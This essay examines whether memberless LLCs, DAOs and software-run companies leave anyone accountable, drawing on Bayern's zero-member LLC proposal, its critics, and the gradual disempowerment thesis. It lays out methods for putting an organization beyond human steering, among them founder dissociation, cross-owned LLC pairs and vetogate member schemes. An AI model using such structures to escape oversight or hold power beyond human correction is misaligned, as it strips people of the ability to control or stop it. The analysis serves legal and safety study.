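# Companies without members and organizations run by software: can their power be credited to any human?

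## What would it mean for an organization to have no human behind it?

An organization ordinarily consists of people, a name and a set of rules. Companies have owners, cities have voters and officials, and charities have boards. Over the past decade, a few legal scholars have argued that American law allows a company to continue after its last owner has left, with software making its decisions. Programmers have also built organizations whose funds and voting rules are managed by computer code. Some of these, and some businesses that AI systems operate, are said to have nobody in charge, which may or may not be true.

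Organizations with no human behind them make it harder to measure how much influence humans have over society. People act on the world largely through organizations, so a measure has to convert an organization's power into the power of particular people. The obvious way is to divide it among the owners, officers or voters. If a company spends $12 million a year and has four equal owners, each gets credit for $3 million. If all four leave and the company keeps spending, this method leaves no one to credit with the $12 million. Dropping the sum from the count would hide a real actor, since the spending still affects suppliers and competitors. Crediting it to the founder, or to whoever wrote the software, requires another rule, and the candidate rules give different answers.

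### The worry behind the measuring

Some researchers want the measurement because they expect human influence to shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, at least much of the time, for two reasons. One is that people apply deliberate pressure by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper suggests may be the larger reason, is that these systems need people. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, so neither can mistreat all these people for long and keep functioning. If AI systems come to do the work and make the decisions more cheaply, that need fades. Deliberate pressure weakens too, because workers who have been replaced can't threaten to strike. Competition is enough to cause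 this, without any AI system plotting it, if firms and governments that keep humans involved lose out to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues draw historical support from oil states, whose governments live on oil revenue, depend less on taxpayers and so can more easily ignore them. The comparison is suggestive, but as they stress, no state has yet run without human officials and soldiers, so the full version of their claim has no precedent to check it against. A company with neither owners nor staff would be a small example of what they fear. They mention this possibility in a single sentence, which says that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". Even such a company would probably need customers, a bank account and electricity, and so might still depend partly on people.

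Their proposed measures include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and an AI share of GDP separate from those of labor and capital. None of these includes a rule for companies without owners. Other recent work doesn't cover organizations either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, but it measured only individuals, such as whether a user holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, because that was the tractable part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a score for human agency from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is distributed among people. This gap matters because a company with no visible owner could, from the outside, be an instance of either of two bad outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, one in which AI concentrates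 power in a few human hands and one in which power passes to the AI systems themselves.

### Persons that are not people

A legal person does not have to be human. It is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, including corporations and governments. New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River in 2017, and Indian law lets a Hindu deity own temple property while human trustees act for it. Medieval canon law already let a monastery hold the buildings that its monks, who had vowed poverty, could not own themselves. The law can give rights and duties to an entity that has no mind, and in practice humans sign on its behalf.

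The most important form here is the limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business. Each state has its own LLC statute, but many share a model text, and the Wisconsin Legislature's definitions match Iowa's nearly word for word. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC is an entity distinct from its members, has perpetual duration and can go to court in its own name. Members have "limited liability" because the company's debts are its own. If it can't pay, its creditors can't pursue a member's house or savings merely because that person is a member.

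A member is, roughly, an owner. By default, the members run the company together with an equal say, a majority settles disagreements over ordinary business, and all of them must agree to sell all the company's property or change its rules. They can instead appoint managers, who need not be members, to run the company. A majority of the members can still remove a manager at any time without giving a reason.

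Iowa's definition of a "person" who may be a member of an LLC covers other companies as well as individuals. An LLC whose only member is a parent corporation therefore has no human member, but it is an ordinary subsidiary. Nobody would call it ownerless, because following the chain of ownership upward normally leads to human shareholders.

The operating agreement sets out who decides what inside the company. It is a private contract among the members (or the declaration of a single member), and it may be written, oral or implied. The statute supplies default rules for anything the agreement doesn't cover. There are a few things the agreement can't change. For example, it can't remove the company's capacity to be sued or alter certain grounds for dissolution, the legal end of a company's ordinary business, after which it may only settle its affairs.

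The operating agreement can also give software a role in running the company. A computer program is hard to fit into Iowa's definition of a person, so it can't easily be named manager. But Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the agreement can make a program's output binding on the company. He thinks this is already common in a small way, since business owners may be paid according to a formula that software works out and no human understands in detail. More boldly, he claims that the last member could then leave and the software would govern a company with no members. An LLC could not begin that way, at least in Iowa, where a new company can do almost nothing until it has had at least one member.

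### Programs that hold money

The other route to an organization without people starts from the blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers. The computers gather new transactions into blocks, use a shared rule to agree which block comes next, and connect each block to the one before it with a cryptographic link. Altering an old entry breaks the links after it, and the altered copy no longer matches the others. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, call such records tamper-resistant but warn against calling them "immutable", since an attacker who controls most of the resources used to make blocks could still replace part of the record.

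A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets according to its code. It is not necessarily a contract in the legal sense. When a user sends it a message with some data, every computer that runs the program has to reach the same result, which the network then records. The program can't look up information outside the blockchain, so if a payout depends on the weather or a share price, someone or something outside has to supply the figure, and the program can't verify that it is true.

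Adding voting to this produces a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Its funds and rules sit in smart contracts, usually under the control of people who hold its governance tokens, which are tradable digital assets that carry votes. For example, a token holder might propose paying a programmer $50,000 from the common fund. The holders vote, typically with one vote per token rather than one per person, and if enough of them agree, the smart contract can release the money without a treasurer's approval. The humans in a DAO are hard to count because, as Yaga and colleagues note, account identifiers on an open blockchain don't correspond one-to-one with users. A hundred voting accounts could belong to a hundred people or to one.

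Even when a program on a blockchain has no administrator, people still have control over the network it runs on. Yaga and colleagues list "no one controls a blockchain!" among the common misconceptions. In 2013 a faulty software release split Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to use a blockchain, into two competing records. Its developers chose which one would survive, knowing that either choice would invalidate some users' transactions. Users can refuse to install an update, and the operators who publish new blocks also have a good deal of power.

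American lawmakers have not settled how to regard DAOs. The CLARITY Act, a US bill on digital assets, would not treat a DAO as a single person or as a group under common control, according to *CLARITY Act Sec by Section*, a summary from Senator Lummis's office. The bill is not law. According to the compliance firm Sumsub (2026), it needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate on September 15, 2026, but only 49 senators supported it and 50 opposed it.

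### Four questions in one phrase

Saying that an organization has "no human behind it" can mean at least four things: that no human is a member, that no human directs it, that no human benefits from it, or that no human can stop it.

Membership is the easiest to check, because it is mostly a matter of documents. For an LLC one needs the operating agreement and the record of who has joined and left. (The agreement may be private, so easy in principle can still mean slow in practice.)

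Steering power is the ability to change what an organization does while it continues to operate. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2013) uses a similar term, "governing person", for someone who directs the company's affairs. But the person with the legal title may not be the one in control. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in distinguishing the right to give orders from the likelihood that they will be obeyed. A member who hasn't looked at the accounts in ten years may have no steering power, while a contractor with the only password has a great deal. Software makes it harder to judge who has steering power. The same paper argues that an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective and permissions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026)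 holds that many decisions now pass through AI systems whose logic can't be reduced to any one person's will. Both claims could be right about different systems, which is a reason to examine cases individually.

Iowa's statute also already separates benefit from membership. A person can become a member of an LLC without acquiring any right to its payouts, and a non-member can own such a right, for example by buying it from a member or keeping it after leaving the company.

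Stopping power is the ability to end or block an organization's activity without being able to direct it. A court may have it, or a bank that can close the organization's account. The state has some too. Iowa's act includes a procedure for administrative dissolution, which can end the ordinary business of a company that no official ever helped run. Someone who can only stop a company can't make it raise wages or change suppliers, though a credible threat to stop it may get some of the same results.

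An organization can have no owner and still have people who run it, benefit from it or can shut it down. A shelter for stray dogs, for example, might be a nonprofit corporation with a board of seven and no voting members, which is a common arrangement. Nobody owns it, and the board can't share out its remaining money if it closes. But the seven people on the board control it, because they set the budget, choose the shelter's director and decide which animals it takes in. The Iowa Legislature makes a similar distinction in its list of who counts as the "governor" of each kind of entity, which names a director or trustee for a nonprofit corporation and a member for a member-managed LLC. It is less clear who benefits from the shelter, since the dogs benefit most but the staff draw salaries and some families get a pet. The board can vote to close the shelter, and a court or a landlord might be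 able to shut it down without having any say over which dogs it accepts. A measure that looked only for owners would credit the shelter's entire budget to no human, an absurd result that has nothing to do with software.

Several kinds of organization might have no human behind them, and they raise different questions. Some are legal designs, such as Bayern's memberless LLC or a pair of companies that are each other's only members. These have no human members, but someone may still hold the password. In a business run by an AI agent, a human may own everything and decide very little. A DAO can have thousands of token holders, any number of whom may never vote. Some smart contracts have no built-in way for anyone, including their creators, to change them. Nobody is a member of such a program or can redirect it, so the remaining questions are who profits from it and whether anyone could still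 stop it.

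## How could an LLC be left with no members and run by software?

Software could run an online file storage business without human employees. Customers would pay a monthly fee and upload their files. The software would rent disk space from large providers such as Amazon or Oracle, keep track of where each file is stored, and send files back on request. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) gives this as an example of software that could have a company as its legal form.

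Software isn't a legal person, so it needs a legal entity to act through. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University and former software developer, proposed using an LLC with no members. A founder forms the LLC, adopts an operating agreement that makes the software's outputs the company's decisions, transfers the software to the company, and withdraws, leaving it with no members. Bayern first described such a company in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He developed the procedure in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016, first published in 2015) and defended the idea against critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

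### How an agreement can adopt a program's output

The procedure depends on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, which holds that an operating agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. For the storage seller, a clause might read, "The company orders whatever capacity the purchasing program enters in its log." If the log shows an order for 40 terabytes at $15 each, the company has ordered 40 terabytes, as if a manager had signed the form. No human has to approve the order or know why the program ordered that amount.

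The idea behind the "equivalence" is that agreements and algorithms are both instructions about what to do under given conditions. Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), gives the example of a trust that pays for the care of a dead person's pet. The trust document is an algorithm that human trustees carry out. Conversely, a utility's software can already read an electricity meter and issue a binding bill that no human has looked at. The equivalence is probably incomplete, because contracts also contain standards, such as good faith, that are hard to write as code. But the technique only requires that an agreement be able to refer to an algorithm.

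The system must have a state or output that a court can verify. If the storage company and a disk-space provider disagree about whether the company ordered 40 terabytes or 400, someone has to be able to prove what the program's output was, which would be hard with a log that anyone could have edited afterwards.

The system doesn't need to be intelligent, because the agreement gives its output legal effect regardless of how the system produced it. The storage seller's purchasing rule could simply be to buy more space from the cheapest provider when free space falls below 10%. A large language model would also qualify, and Bayern writes that an animal would too. He considers this an advantage because the law can apply without anyone first settling how to measure intelligence or what consciousness requires.

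Bayern notes that people can carry out an algorithm, just as computers can. An agreement could defer to a written procedure that five employees follow, or to a program whose settings an outside contractor adjusts every week. Such a company might have no members but still have people with the power to steer it.

### What the law does as the founder sets up and leaves

The founder forms the company in the routine way, by filing paperwork with a state, and becomes its sole member. Nobody now disputes that one person can own an LLC, although several generations ago lawyers regarded the one-owner company as a loophole.

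The founder then adopts the operating agreement with the clauses that defer to the software. Most of the law here comes from the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for the LLC statutes of more than twenty states. Under that act, the agreement binds the company whether or not the company has signed it. But a New York appeals court held in *Wythe Berry v. Goldman* that an LLC that hasn't signed its own operating agreement isn't a party to it and has no obligations under it, as Smith, Miller and Pfingsten explain in *Drawing the Line*. A careful founder in New York would sign twice, once personally and once for the company.

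An agreement to do whatever a program outputs may also be too vague to enforce, an objection Bayern draws from the work of Lauren Scholz, a colleague at Florida State. He replies that courts routinely enforce vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. This seems right for the storage seller, because its pricing and purchasing rules would fit on a few pages. His reply seems weaker for a system that can propose any transaction, because the founder has agreed to an open-ended range of acts, even if each one is perfectly verifiable once it happens.

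Next, the founder transfers the system to the LLC. An LLC can own physical and intangible property, so the company can take title to any machines, the code and the domain name. It can also hold accounts with disk-space providers in its own name. But a founder who remembers the administrator password can still rewrite the software after the company owns it.

Last, the founder "dissociates", which is the statutory term for ceasing to be a member. Until then, the software runs the company only with the founder's permission, because a sole member can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time, but once the founder leaves, there is no member to rewrite it.

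A founder who leaves the LLC can still be entitled to its profits. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* notes that under the uniform act's default rule, any payouts go in equal shares to members and dissociated members. If the storage company ever paid out a profit, a founder who had been its only member would receive all of it under this rule. The operating agreement can change this, for example by directing any surplus into lower prices.

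It may seem odd that anyone would give up a working business. Bayern suggests that some people would do it for the technical challenge, and that customers might help to pay for a service that has no need to make a profit. His later book puts more weight on commitment: a founder may want to prove that nobody, the founder included, can interfere later. People storing family photographs for forty years might prefer a seller whose owner can't be tempted to triple the price, because there is no owner. (They might also prefer one with somebody to telephone.)

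### The rule that dissolves an LLC without members

The founder's departure creates a legal problem, since LLC statutes normally dissolve a company that goes too long without members. The statutes allow some time because such gaps arise in ordinary life. In Bayern's example, a surviving parent is the sole member of an LLC that holds the family's assets. When that parent dies, the operating agreement gives the children thirty days to elect to become members. The company may have no members during that time, and dissolving it at the moment of death would help nobody.

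Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members." The 2013 revision adds a way to avoid this. Before the 90 days run out, whoever holds a majority of the rights to payouts can consent to a new member, who then joins. In Bayern's design, that holder would by default be the departed founder, who could therefore decide to rejoin. A founder who wants the departure to be final has to give up those rights or exclude this option in the agreement.

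The agreement may also remove the 90-day limit unless the act makes that limit mandatory. The act lists the provisions that an agreement can't change. The list includes the grounds for dissolution by a court and the state's power of administrative dissolution, but not the 90-day rule. In 2014 Bayern inferred that an agreement could set the rule aside, though he allowed that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite the official comment on the 2013 revision, which treats every cause of dissolution except judicial and administrative dissolution as a default rule. On that reading, one sentence in the operating agreement is enough: "The absence of members, for any length of time, does not dissolve the company."

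The case for letting a founder remove the 90-day limit looks strong, although the comment doesn't have the force of law and each state enacts its own version of the text. Whether courts would tolerate a company that then continues forever is a separate question, and Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks they would not.

New York's rule is probably harder to use, though it looks more inviting at first. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014), an LLC with no members dissolves unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and to become a member or have an assignee become one. The representative must do this within "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement sets. Bayern reads this as explicit permission for a company to go without members for as long as its agreement provides,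 so a founder could set the period at 500 years.

But the 180 days are a deadline for admitting a new member. Once someone joins, their membership counts from the moment the old one ended, so in law there was never a gap. It is therefore unclear what status a company has during a 500-year wait for a new member whom nobody intends to admit. The provision for admitting a new member applies "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement," which might let the founder do without one altogether. It might equally mean only that an agreement can rule out admitting one, in which case the company dissolves at once. The uniform act supports Bayern's argument more firmly.

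He needs only one favorable state, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, including who its members are. The storage company would ordinarily have to register in other states where it does business, but that wouldn't change its membership rules.

### The storage company at work

Suppose the founder has left and the time limit on operating without members does not apply. A customer pays $5 for a month of storage through an automated interface. The payment might be in cryptocurrency. Bayern began with cryptocurrency in 2014 because a program can receive and spend bitcoins without a bank, and banks have to verify who their customers are. But an LLC can legally hold a bank account, so software that operates through one is not limited to cryptocurrency. The program then spends, say, $3 of the $5 on capacity from a provider, for whom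 this is an ordinary sale to a company.

The contracts with customers describe what the algorithms do and their limits. The company might promise, for example, that the program stores three copies of each file and checks them every night, instead of promising to take reasonable care. Only the customer and the LLC are parties to the contract. The program is not an agent in the legal sense either, because American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, here the company, even when it malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw. If a bug causes the program to offer ten years of storage for one cent, the company has made that offer and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake to get out of it.

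Now a customer loses her wedding photographs and sues. State law requires the company to keep a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts court papers, and the operating agreement can't waive this. The agent passes the papers to the software. If the software doesn't respond, the customer can win by default, so a company that ignored court papers would lose its money to anyone who filed a claim. Bayern suggests two simple remedies. The program can include a rule that hires a lawyer whenever court papers arrive, or the founder can put a lawyer on retainer before leaving, with power only to defend lawsuits. In 2014 he doubted that AI could respond properly to a lawsuit. Current systems can read a complaint and write to a law firm, so the software could now do more than follow a fixed rule.

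If the customer wins, she collects from whatever the company owns. She might also sue the founder. Limited liability doesn't protect members from claims over their own negligence, and Bayern thinks a designer who releases an unreasonably dangerous system probably stays liable. He concedes that a selfish developer may therefore have little reason to use the LLC.

This gives the software a narrow kind of legal standing. Bayern's claim covers only private law: making contracts, owning property, employing people, suing and being sued. He treats whether such a company would have free speech or any other constitutional right as a separate question. Outside regulation applies as it would to any other LLC. A regulator can forbid the storage company to do something, and the state can dissolve it administratively, typically for failing to pay fees or file reports. (None of this reassures Lynn LoPucki,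 a law professor who sees a danger to human survival in Bayern's premises.) One check weakens when the founder leaves, because under the uniform act a member applies to a court to dissolve a company for unlawful or fraudulent conduct, and this company has no members.

### Two designs that keep formal members

Bayern has two fallbacks in case a state insists that every LLC have a member. One is cross-ownership, in which two companies are each other's only members:

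1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the sole member of each.
2. The founder gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder leaves both.

A might sell the storage while B holds the code and the domain name. The 90-day period never starts, because each company always has a member. Anyone who traces A's ownership reaches B and then A again, without finding a human.

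Corporate law has long blocked a version of this. In Delaware, a corporation's shares carry no vote while they belong to another corporation that it controls, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that the scheme would work even if neither company voted. If they can vote, however, B's software could vote to amend A's operating agreement, an option that a single memberless company lacks. The programs could then change rules that the founder meant to be permanent. A founder who wanted to prevent this would also have to draft the agreements to rule out such amendments.

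The other fallback is to keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern borrows the political scientists' term "vetogates" for points in a procedure where someone can block a change. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and widely scattered, each of whom accepts a small payment for joining. Any new business decision or amendment to the operating agreement needs 990 votes. The organizer then pays 20 members a little more to promise to vote no on everything. Even if every other member votes yes, the total is 980, ten short. Eleven refusals are enough to block a change, so even if nine of the 20 broke their promise, the members still could not interfere with the software.

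Few founders would need to go that far. Four friends who like the storage project could all stay on as members, require unanimity for any interference with the software, and sign private contracts not to interfere. Even a sole member can be restricted to some extent, because the uniform act lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval or some stated condition before it can be amended. The more demanding the procedure for interfering with the software or amending the agreement, the more closely the company resembles one with no members.

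Any one of the thousand human members could ask a court to dissolve the company on the ground that carrying on its business under the agreement is no longer reasonably practicable, and the agreement can't remove that right. Courts grant such requests sparingly, and would be unlikely to dissolve a storage company that is still returning people's files. Bayern suggests that the organizer could also have members promise by private contract not to sue. Without such a promise, each member has weak stopping power, but would need to recruit 989 others to have any steering power.

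## Would statutes and courts let a memberless LLC stand?

The main legal objection to Bayern's design concerns its last step, the founder's departure. Matthew Scherer argued that the company could not carry on for long afterwards, first in three blog posts in 2017 and then in a Nevada Law Journal article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). In his 2019 reply, Bayern accepted that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on, and addressed only what the statutes mean now.

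According to Scherer, a memberless LLC can exist only briefly, until another human owner takes over or the business ends, while Bayern argues that it can last indefinitely. Their dispute is only about membership and doesn't settle who controls the company.

### What the definitions imply

New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons." Scherer reads this literally and concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires." He argues that a later section provides such a context because it sets out when a memberless LLC dissolves and when it doesn't, which would be pointless if an LLC couldn't exist without members. He adds that the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for the states, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive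 rules out of definitions.

Two law professors had much the same argument about partnerships in 2012. Robert Hillman argued that a partnership must dissolve when the second-to-last partner leaves, because a partnership is by definition an association of two or more persons. Donald Weidner, the partnership act's former official reporter, replied that Hillman relied too heavily on the definition, since the act had three separate articles on how partnerships break up.

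Bayern's reply seems right, but it establishes only that an LLC can exist without members for a while. As Bayern himself points out, the definition doesn't settle how long that may be.

Scherer similarly argues that under the uniform act every LLC must be either member-managed or manager-managed, and that a company run by software is neither. But the act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that isn't manager-managed. A company with no managers therefore counts as member-managed even if it has no members, which sounds odd but largely answers the objection.

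Scherer's weakest argument is about pronouns. New York's statute refers to a manager as him or her, and in 2017 he inferred from this that managers must be human. By the time of the article, he claimed only that the wording was a "legislative Freudian slip" that revealed what legislators had in mind. Bayern notes that companies have managed other companies for decades, in New York and elsewhere, and that an Illinois statute uses "his or her" for an applicant that may be a corporation.

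### A grace period or a permission?

Scherer's argument is stronger on the statutes' purpose than on their wording. If statutes allow a gap in membership only so that heirs or successors can step in, a founder who removes the 90-day limit, intending that nobody will ever join, defeats that purpose. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's reading of both the New York statute and the uniform act "questionable," and cites Scherer's posts for the view that memberless LLCs can exist only briefly.

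Bayern replies that legislators have provided for memberless companies on purpose, and for reasons unrelated to death. A lawyer may form an LLC in advance and keep it "on the shelf" until a client needs one. The uniform act allows a company to have no members when the state files its certificate, and a co-reporter for the act later wrote that the drafters had debated the point considerably. North Carolina dropped its requirement of at least one initial member. In Minnesota the 90-day period doesn't start until a first member has joined. Virginia goes furthest, since an LLC there can begin without members and the statute sets no default deadline for appointing a new member after the last one leaves.

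These examples show that memberless companies already exist in American law. They are weaker evidence that the law is meant to let such a company run on its own. A shelf company does almost nothing until it has an owner, and Bayern concedes that it differs from a company that trades on its own. Even in Virginia, the rule about appointing the next member seems to imply that there will be one.

Bayern has a stronger argument in the list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, which omits the 90-day rule. Scherer argued in 2017 that an agreement can't settle when an LLC must dissolve, because nothing in the uniform act expressly authorizes it to. Bayern points out that the agreement needs no such authorization, because the act lets it govern the company's activities in general, apart from the listed exceptions. A judge might still suspect that the drafters left the 90-day rule off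 the list because nobody had imagined a founder who wanted a company to stay memberless permanently.

Losing this argument wouldn't end the company at once. Scherer supported his account of dissolution with a 1934 New York decision that described a dissolved corporation as extinct and unable to sue, but the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Today a dissolved company can still sue, sell property and collect debts while it settles its affairs, which may take years. Nonmembers can do this work, and Bayern suggests that software could too. Even so, a dissolved storage company would be returning files rather than signing up customers, so Scherer would get most of what he wants.

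### An agreement with nobody left to agree

The software's decisions bind the company only because the operating agreement gives them that effect. An agreement normally has parties, and it is unclear who they are once the founder has gone. If the agreement lapsed when the last membership ended, the program would immediately lose its authority. The clause removing the 90-day limit would also have no effect, because it is part of the same agreement.

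The strongest argument that the agreement survives the founder's exit is that the uniform act binds the company itself to it, so one party remains. Bayern also reads Minnesota's statute as expressly allowing for a company with an operating agreement but no members. One-member LLCs already stretch the ordinary idea of a contract, since their agreements begin as one person's declaration. In Bayern's view, company law has been shifting power from members to agreements for decades.

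New York is riskier. Because of *Wythe Berry*, a founder who forgot to sign on the company's behalf might leave behind an agreement with no parties.

Even where the agreement survives, it is hard to enforce in practice. In an ordinary LLC, a member who thinks the managers have broken the agreement can sue them. In a memberless LLC, the only remaining party is the company, which acts through the program whose conduct is in question. A founder could hire an outsider to sue if the program departs from its rules, but that person would hold some power to stop the program.

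### Would a court call it absurd?

Judges sometimes refuse to apply a statute literally when the result would be absurd, and Scherer expects them to do so with memberless LLCs. He quotes a legal dictionary's statement that law orders "human activities and relations," with the stress on "human." Bayern thinks the real objection is that his proposal is "too crazy for courts to tolerate," though he admits that this phrase is his own and not quite Scherer's.

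Bayern would happily give up a literal reading of a statute if it led to bad results, let alone absurd ones, but he argues that Scherer never identifies a bad result. Statutes already allow memberless companies, and software already accepts online shoppers' orders without a person approving them. Scherer objects only to combining the two, mainly, according to Bayern, because it hasn't happened before. If the fear is abuse, Bayern would rather debate the abuse. Anonymous LLCs have made it much harder to find out who owns expensive real estate, yet nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason.

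Bayern also stresses that the design removes only members' internal oversight, and that outsiders keep their power to stop the organization. He gives the example of an organization whose software awards grants to anyone who produces a formally verifiable mathematical proof. The organizers might well prefer to have no say over who gets the money, and the beneficiaries would be human, though none would be members.

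Another of his arguments is less convincing. He doubts that an idea can be absurd if scholars have debated it seriously for decades, and he cites the European Parliament's proposal to give advanced robots a special legal status as "electronic persons." But courts could still reject an idea that scholars have debated for decades. And a parliament that asks for a new legal status presumably thinks that existing law doesn't supply one.

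American legislation helps him more. Vermont lets one type of LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, and Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. A judge in one of those states would have trouble calling software governance absurd, though whether the company also needs a member is a separate question.

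Bayern expects memberless companies to look as unremarkable in time as one-person companies, which are now routine. In 1938 Warner Fuller wrote that general incorporation statutes, with rare exceptions, didn't expressly authorize a corporation with a single owner, and that on a fair reading of the statutes, legislators didn't seem even to have considered one. In 1953 Bernard Cataldo still found it "most doubtful" that anyone had intended corporate law to cover such companies, yet he reported that courts had generally approved them.

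The comparison with the one-person company favors Bayern in one respect. Judges accepted that company although the statutes seemed to leave it out, whereas Bayern can point to provisions that mention companies without members. But the one-person company still had an owner who wanted its profits and could tell it what to do. Many ordinary business owners had a use for it, while few people so far have asked for a company that nobody owns. Lawyers are also more likely to remember the strange structures that courts came to accept than the ones that courts rejected. So the history is a good reason not to assume that courts will reject a structure because it is strange, but it is poor evidence that a judge would accept a company with no owner.

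### Who would bring the case, and when?

Probably nobody would sue when the founder left, because nobody else would know. The operating agreement is private, and the certificate the founder files with the state lists only basic facts such as the company's name, address and registered agent. By the time anyone objected, the company would have been doing business for months or years.

Bayern imagines an intelligent robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors sue after discovering that a robot controls the owner. Bayern can't see what claim they would have, since nobody has wronged them. It is also unclear what a court should do with the house if it dissolved the company. The seller can't fairly keep the money and get the house back, and it would be strange for the state to seize it. An online business might have completed millions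 of transactions before anyone sued.

Past sales are hard to undo, which is a reason to leave them alone but not much of a reason to let the company make new ones. A court could uphold the purchase of the house and still order the company to settle its affairs. Bayern's argument is also easier to make with neighbors as the plaintiffs, because they have lost nothing. The founder's heirs might gain a great deal from dissolution. If the founder kept the right to payouts, the heirs could receive whatever remained after the company paid its debts. A supplier trying to escape a bad contract might argue that the company had already dissolved before signing it. Neither the heirs nor the supplier would need a general right to object to ownerless companies.

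Bayern adds that the people behind such a company could defeat a challenge by rewriting its private documents during the case or by falsely naming someone as a member. He is probably right that this would be hard to detect. But if those people can rewrite the operating agreement, they have steering power, and the company was never really without humans.

### Is one permissive state enough?

Bayern's argument that one favorable state is enough rests on other states deferring to the law of a company's home state, a principle that the Delaware Supreme Court called well established for corporations in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). LoPucki, who doubts the memberless reading, agrees that an entity can do business almost anywhere under the entity law of the place where it formed. States also compete for the fees. Delaware drew more than a quarter of its revenue from them in 2005, so a small state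 might see a reason to be accommodating. (Delaware itself may not, since a draft there includes a rule against memberless companies.)

Other legislatures can resist this arrangement. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes statutes in Idaho and Utah that bar courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing artificial intelligence as a legal person. If a software-run LLC from Virginia sued a customer in Utah, it would have a good reply to an objection based on that state's statute, because the legal person is the LLC and the software is only its property. A hostile judge could answer that Bayern himself presents the technique as a way for software to get "a very close surrogate for legal personhood."

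An Ohio bill would void any appointment of an AI system to a corporate governance role. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a 2025 commentary on the bill, asks whether this would reach a corporation from another state that allows such appointments. The same doubt would arise for an LLC, although Bayern's design does not appoint the software to any role, because the agreement adopts its output. His one-state argument therefore depends on other states continuing to defer, and he limits it to "current law."

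### Two companies that own each other

Most of these difficulties disappear when two LLCs own each other, because each always has the other as a member. That member should also satisfy New York's requirement of "one or more persons."

Scherer seems to accept that this works. In his 2017 post on New York law, he saw no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup," which Bayern cites as agreement. His later article also says that an AI system could effectively control an LLC and so have the functional equivalent of legal personhood. But finding no obvious obstacle in the statute is a limited concession, because a judge who believed that every company must have humans behind it would find two companies that own each other no better than one company with no members.

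LoPucki makes the same distinction, doubting that the statutes allow a memberless LLC but accepting that they allow a cross-owned pair, or "dyad." The conclusions in PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* are more guarded and depend on courts upholding the maneuver. The pair may be harder to challenge in any case, because a founder can form the two companies in different states, which makes it harder to gather evidence and choose a court.

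A cautious founder would therefore form two companies, which makes the long argument over memberless LLCs less important in practice. A regulator who looked only for companies with no listed members would miss some that no human owns.

### Recent readings and the missing ruling

The question was still open in 2026. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) sides with Bayern in a long footnote. Like Bayern, Fagan starts from the fact that the uniform act's list omits the 90-day rule. Fagan adds an old rule of interpretation, that listing some things implies excluding the rest, and infers that legislators didn't mean to make the lack of members a compulsory ground for dissolution.

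In the main text Fagan is much more doubtful, writing that entities without human managers are "likely prohibited" and that whether one could lawfully continue past 90 days "remains uncertain." This is partly because the main text also covers other kinds of business. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human. Partnerships have historically needed at least two partners, so Fagan thinks it perhaps unlikely that one could lawfully continue after all its human partners had left. But the 90-day remark plainly includes LLCs. Fagan later imagines a program that founds its own company and keeps the profits, and qualifies the assumption that the law would allow this with "(wildly?)".

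Fagan reasons that if the law prohibits such entities, responsibility stays with human managers and owners, and nobody needs new rules for taxing the entities or holding them liable. That would also make it easier to credit the entities' power to someone. But an unlawful company could spend money for years before a court ruled on it.

Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a DAO formed as a Wyoming LLC, or hold a membership interest in one. This goes further than Bayern's design, because the AI itself would have to qualify as a member.

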